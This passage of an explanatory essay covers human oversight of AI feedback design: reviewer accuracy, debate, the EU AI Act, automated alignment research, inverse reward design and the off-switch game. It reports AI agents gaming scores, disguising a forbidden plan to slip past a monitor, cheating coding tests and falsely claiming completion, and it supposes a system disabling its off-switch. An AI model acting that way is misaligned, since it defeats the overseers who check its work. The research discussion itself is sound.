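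In the same study, CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases (87.5 per cent), more often than the doctors who reviewed its answers. The doctors' final answers were right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong (34 per cent) and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right (10 per cent). If all mistakes are equally serious, a reviewer with those rates helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time.

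Since every doctor answered first, the experiment can't show how much the order helped. Some doctors might have improved by looking at the question again. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested different orders in a randomised trial. *AI Consilium* reports that doctors working with the AI did better than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first or second opinion, but not clearly better than the AI alone. Asking the doctor first still has a practical advantage, because the company can see when a doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's.

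### Evidence, critics and debate

Showing evidence beside an answer may help a reviewer, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked the doctors whether CORA's sources supported its answer.

| | Doctor saw support in the sources | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer after being wrong | 76.9% | 34.0% |
| Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% | 92.0% |

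The second row covers only 48 cases, and the researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain some of the difference. Still, the result is consistent with other findings. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average, and *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which visual explanations did not protect clinicians from biased recommendations.

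Duolingo's proctors had to look for evidence that the software had not selected. The telephone company could have its reviewer do the same by showing them the whole bill and contract and asking them to find the clause that justifies a charge. If the assistant quotes the clause, the reviewer may miss an exception on the next page. Finding evidence independently takes longer, so the company should reserve this kind of review for cases where the formula allows an expensive one.

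When an output is too long or technical for a reviewer to check unaided, another AI model can criticise it first. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model trained to criticise code caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, because they filtered its claims.

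In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. Unlike CORA's citations, a debate gives one side a reason to expose a misleading quotation. But these questions had a definite answer in a text, and both experiments used models that are now old. It is less clear whether a judge could follow a debate about, say, the safety of a large program, where an honest argument may be harder to understand than a false one.

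### What the law requires

Governments often require human oversight without checking that it works. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 such policies and finds two flaws. People are generally unable to provide the oversight the policies expect, and the requirement then makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. Green proposes instead that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that any human oversight works.

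Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include some used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
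- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Oversight measures must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

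Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision, and it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could have overridden any suggestion but mostly didn't. To show that its oversight is effective, a provider could plant known errors among real cases, as Duolingo did, and report how many errors its reviewers caught and how many correct decisions they overturned. The telephone company's assistant probably isn't high-risk under the Act, but the company needs the same two figures to work out whether its reviews are worth £4.50 or nothing.

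## Should people keep control of how feedback is designed?

People should keep choosing the goal and approving changes to the target. There is much less reason for them to write every measure and grader, because AI systems already do some of that work faster than experienced researchers. Human control matters most when there is no agreed standard for checking a result, or when a mistake would be hard to notice or undo.

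### Four design tasks

Designing feedback involves four tasks, and AI systems are not equally ready for all of them.

| Task | Example for the billing assistant | What AI can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | Should customers understand every charge, or just pay the right amount with little effort? | Suggest options and summarise customers' views, but not answer for the choice |
| Writing the measure | Turn "understands the bill" into something an auditor can score | Draft and compare many versions, given some evidence of success |
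| Building and checking graders | Write the program that checks balances and the rubric for explanations | Build many graders and find faults in them, though its checks may share its mistakes |
| Deciding when to change them | Give thumbs-ups less weight after complaints about false refunds | Flag odd results and propose a change |

The last task often depends on noticing something that no existing measure covers. For example, OpenAI staff who used a long-running model encountered failures that its tests had missed.

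OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) describes how the company divides research work between people and AI. By mid-August its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) were putting in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. But people still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

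These are one company's measurements of itself, and the amount of text an agent produces is a poor guide to its influence. A one-line suggestion to reward shorter chats could affect customers more than the thousands of lines of code that implement it.

### What automation can already do

In 2023 researchers at Nvidia and several universities built Eureka, a system for training simulated robots. GPT-4 wrote reward functions as code, then revised the code based on how robots trained with it behaved. Its rewards worked better than those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 tasks. People still supplied the score that defined success on each task, so they decided what the robots should achieve.

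Later systems took over more of the research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that retrains language models, with minimal human intervention, to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias. Anthropic also reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues that because models now help develop their successors, safety research may need similar help to keep up.

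In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a larger test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. If an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

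For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that training had closed:

(score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps closed, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Closing 80, 80 and 0 per cent of the three gaps scores 0, while closing 50 per cent of each scores 50. An ordinary average would have been higher for the first result. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions.

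According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average, and cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This weakens one argument for human control, that experts are needed to choose the right research direction.

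Unlike the agents, however, the human researchers could not test and revise their proposals. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it was probably partly due to luck. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. But the agents' best method did only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

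In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65 per cent of the gap on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising directly for the Petri score, so 65 per cent may overstate how well its version would behave elsewhere.

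A monitor found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, since the monitor could miss cheating that did not appear in an agent's written reasoning.

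People had already chosen the ten failures, validated the benchmarks and decided which lost abilities would disqualify a method. These decisions determined what the scores meant. When agents optimised against only one benchmark, their improvements did not generalise, so a poor choice here would have wasted the rest of the work.

The best argument for automation may be the amount of material. A person who spent two hours checking each of the 1,601 methods would need more than a year and a half of full-time work. Labelling the exchanges that the Qwen team's AI judge labelled would have taken a person nearly 9,000 hours at one minute each. A developer with 5,000 training environments would need 10,000 hours to spend two hours on each grader. If people had to approve every grader, they would therefore end up approving graders they had not checked. They could instead inspect a random sample, plus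 the graders for the most harmful mistakes.

### Choosing between values

Suppose the telephone company has to decide how its assistant should treat customers behind on their bills. The assistant could press them to pay quickly, which helps keep prices down for everyone else, or give them more time, which spares people in difficulty. A survey can count how many customers prefer each policy, but it can't determine how many slightly lower bills would justify one family losing its phone line.

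Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, take the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better, but they aren't exactly equal. Dobbe and colleagues distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists and a system could learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not yet agreed on a standard. Designers can easily confuse the two. Under indeterminacy, more data about people's preferences can't reveal the standard, so people have to settle it by deliberation.

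In this view, dissent is a form of feedback. If a debt charity objects to the assistant's treatment of late payers, it is disputing what the ratings are for, so the company should not record the objection as one more low rating. Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, adds that a new technology can change the activity that people are trying to judge. Nobody had a concept of jaywalking until cars changed how people used roads. Self-driving cars may likewise create behaviour that today's idea of good driving doesn't cover, so designers can't fully define fairness or safety beforehand.

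The argument shows that somebody has to decide, but not that it must be a person. An AI system could read every complaint and propose a policy that more customers would accept than the manager's own. The reason to involve a person is that people and companies can be held accountable. Customers can sue a company, a regulator can fine it and a board can dismiss a manager, but these sanctions have no obvious equivalent for a model. This is a reason for a person to approve the goal, though an AI system could still draft it. The approval is worth little unless the manager sees the alternatives, knows who would lose from each and has the authority to refuse.

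Deliberation may only confirm what the most influential group wanted, because the people affected have unequal power, as Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge. It is also too slow to use for every change to a rubric.

### The same mistake at every stage

An AI system that writes a measure, trains a model on it and grades the result may make the same mistake three times. Suppose three checks each miss 10 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss only one fault in 1,000. If the same model runs all three checks and never notices 8 per cent of faults, together they miss about 80 in 1,000, though each check can still miss 10 per cent overall. A designer who looked at each check separately would see no difference between the two cases.

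Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute apply this concern to AI safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They argue that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment of a model's safety even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. They are most concerned about tasks without clear criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding what a model's good score on an honesty test implies about its behaviour in situations too dangerous to try.

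Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in research done by AI to be harder for reviewers to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make unfamiliar mistakes. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested. Agents that share training data and internal settings are also likely to make the same errors, and they may produce more evidence than anyone can check for hidden connections.

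These arguments are mainly theoretical, though Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Chen and colleagues chose failures with existing benchmarks partly because mistakes are easier to detect there, so their success is weak evidence about the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. Even in Chen and colleagues' study, the monitor ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it checked.

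Human researchers share assumptions as well. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and a new theory led them to abandon the idea. A check needs to be independent, and a person who only reads an AI system's summary of its own tests provides very little independence. A program from another supplier might provide more. Adding agents is not a dependable substitute, since Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. If an AI system writes the billing assistant's rubric, the telephone company could have someone phone 50 customers who had never been part of its tests and ask them to explain their last bill.

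### Treating a target as evidence

Designers write a target with certain situations in mind, but the system may later encounter others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, give the example of Alice, who builds a robot to reach a destination quickly and stay off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt. Her reward doesn't account for lava, because she never thought of it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive through it.

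In inverse reward design, the system treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Formally, the chance that a designer who wants w writes the reward v is proportional to

e^(β × average value of the resulting behaviour)

The value is what w assigns to the behaviour that v produces in the training situations, and β reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer which wishes could explain the reward it received.

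Suppose Alice either regards lava as harmless or values crossing it at −100, and the system initially assigns equal probability to each. She wrote her reward for maps without lava, where the two views lead to the same behaviour, so the reward doesn't show which one she holds. If crossing the lava saves two points of travel time, a robot that follows the written reward literally counts only that gain and crosses. A system that considers both possibilities calculates the expected value of crossing as 2 − 50 = −48 and goes around.

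Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world, where a robot planned for the worst reward among those it considered plausible. It avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took its reward literally, even when it had no sensor category for lava, although every method did worse when a classifier first sorted all terrain into grass, dirt or target. One drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The approach also requires the designer's real wishes to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and the experiments assumed simple rewards and simple mistakes.

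Instead of avoiding unfamiliar situations, a system can ask its designer about them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method to do this, and *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask for preferences about the situations where they are most uncertain. The billing assistant could do something similar. If its developers tested "keep chats short" only on questions about balances, that target is poor evidence of how they would want the assistant to answer a customer whose husband has just died, so the assistant should ask a member of staff.

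### When does a system gain by deferring?

Whether a system has reason to accept correction depends on how sure it is of its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a system that tries to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what the person wants. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. It doesn't know how much the action is worth to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

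Suppose the billing assistant could move a customer to another tariff. The move is worth £40 to the customer if it suits them and costs them £60 if it doesn't. If the assistant estimates a 70 per cent chance that it suits them, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = £10 on average. Asking a person who always judges correctly prevents the bad moves and raises the average to 0.7 × 40 = £28. The table also covers people who sometimes judge wrongly, at the same rate for good moves as for bad ones.

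| Chance that the move suits the customer | Person's error rate | Act at once | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | £10 | £28 | £18 |
| 70% | 10% | £10 | £23.40 | £13.40 |
| 70% | 40% | £10 | £9.60 | −£0.40 |
| 95% | 0% | £35 | £38 | £3 |
| 95% | 10% | £35 | £33.90 | −£1.10 |
| 100% | 10% | £40 | £36 | −£4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a system never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational person, and that it gains if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. A system that is certain of its target gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfectly rational person, and loses if the person ever errs. Sometimes a system should not defer, as when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to nursery and the child could switch it off.

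Designers can't solve the problem by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything and be of little use. In the model, a system creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty does more damage when the system has more actions to choose from. The proof assumes that the person's decision is the system's only source of information. If the system could learn about the customer another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself.

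Most language models train on a reward that the training process treats as correct, so the result doesn't show that they will accept correction. It does support letting people change the target, especially since timely updates can make up for an incomplete target in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. But it supports human control only if the people in charge know something useful that the system does not.

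### Which people?

"Human control" usually means control by a developer's staff, who may know little about the people affected. Some developers have tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults, a sample meant to be broadly representative, for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Participants voted on principles for a chatbot and could add their own, and Anthropic trained a model on a constitution based on the results. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The new model showed less bias across nine social categories than a model trained on the staff's constitution, and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

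For its collective alignment project, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world in 2025 about how its models should behave. Their views largely matched the company's Model Spec. OpenAI changed the document to address some of the disagreements, but did not adopt every suggestion.

Both projects gave the public some influence over a written standard. The companies still decided what to ask, which answers to act on and how to turn the text into rewards. A representative sample of 1,000 people will also include only about ten from a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, so their votes will rarely change the result. For its policy on late payers, the telephone company should therefore recruit extra customers who have been in debt, and publish its reasons if it overrules them.

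### Approval before a large training run

Someone also has to decide whether a target and its graders are good enough to train on. One proposal is to require a safety case, a practice that safety-critical industries adopted long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, and proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough before building it and before releasing it.

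OpenAI has moved towards this position. In August 2026 it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In September it asked for documented safety arguments during frontier training and wrote that it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely.

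Controlling one run does not limit training as a whole. After OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall. Some of the work on other models may have been safer, but a company that approves only its largest runs could miss a badly designed target in a smaller one.

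A safety case is also only as good as the judgement behind it. Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which people set the targets and assemble the evidence, and a later one in which AI systems invent the metrics and increasingly write the assessments. People would then act rather like a body that funds research and reads the reports. A company could move from the first stage to the second through many small delegations, without anyone deciding to.

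A two-page document before each retraining could be enough for the telephone company. It would include the goal, the reasons for thinking the target tracks it, the results of the held-out check and the findings that would stop the training. A named manager would sign it, and someone outside the team could object. An AI system could draft most of the text, but the auditor should send the held-out results directly to the manager.
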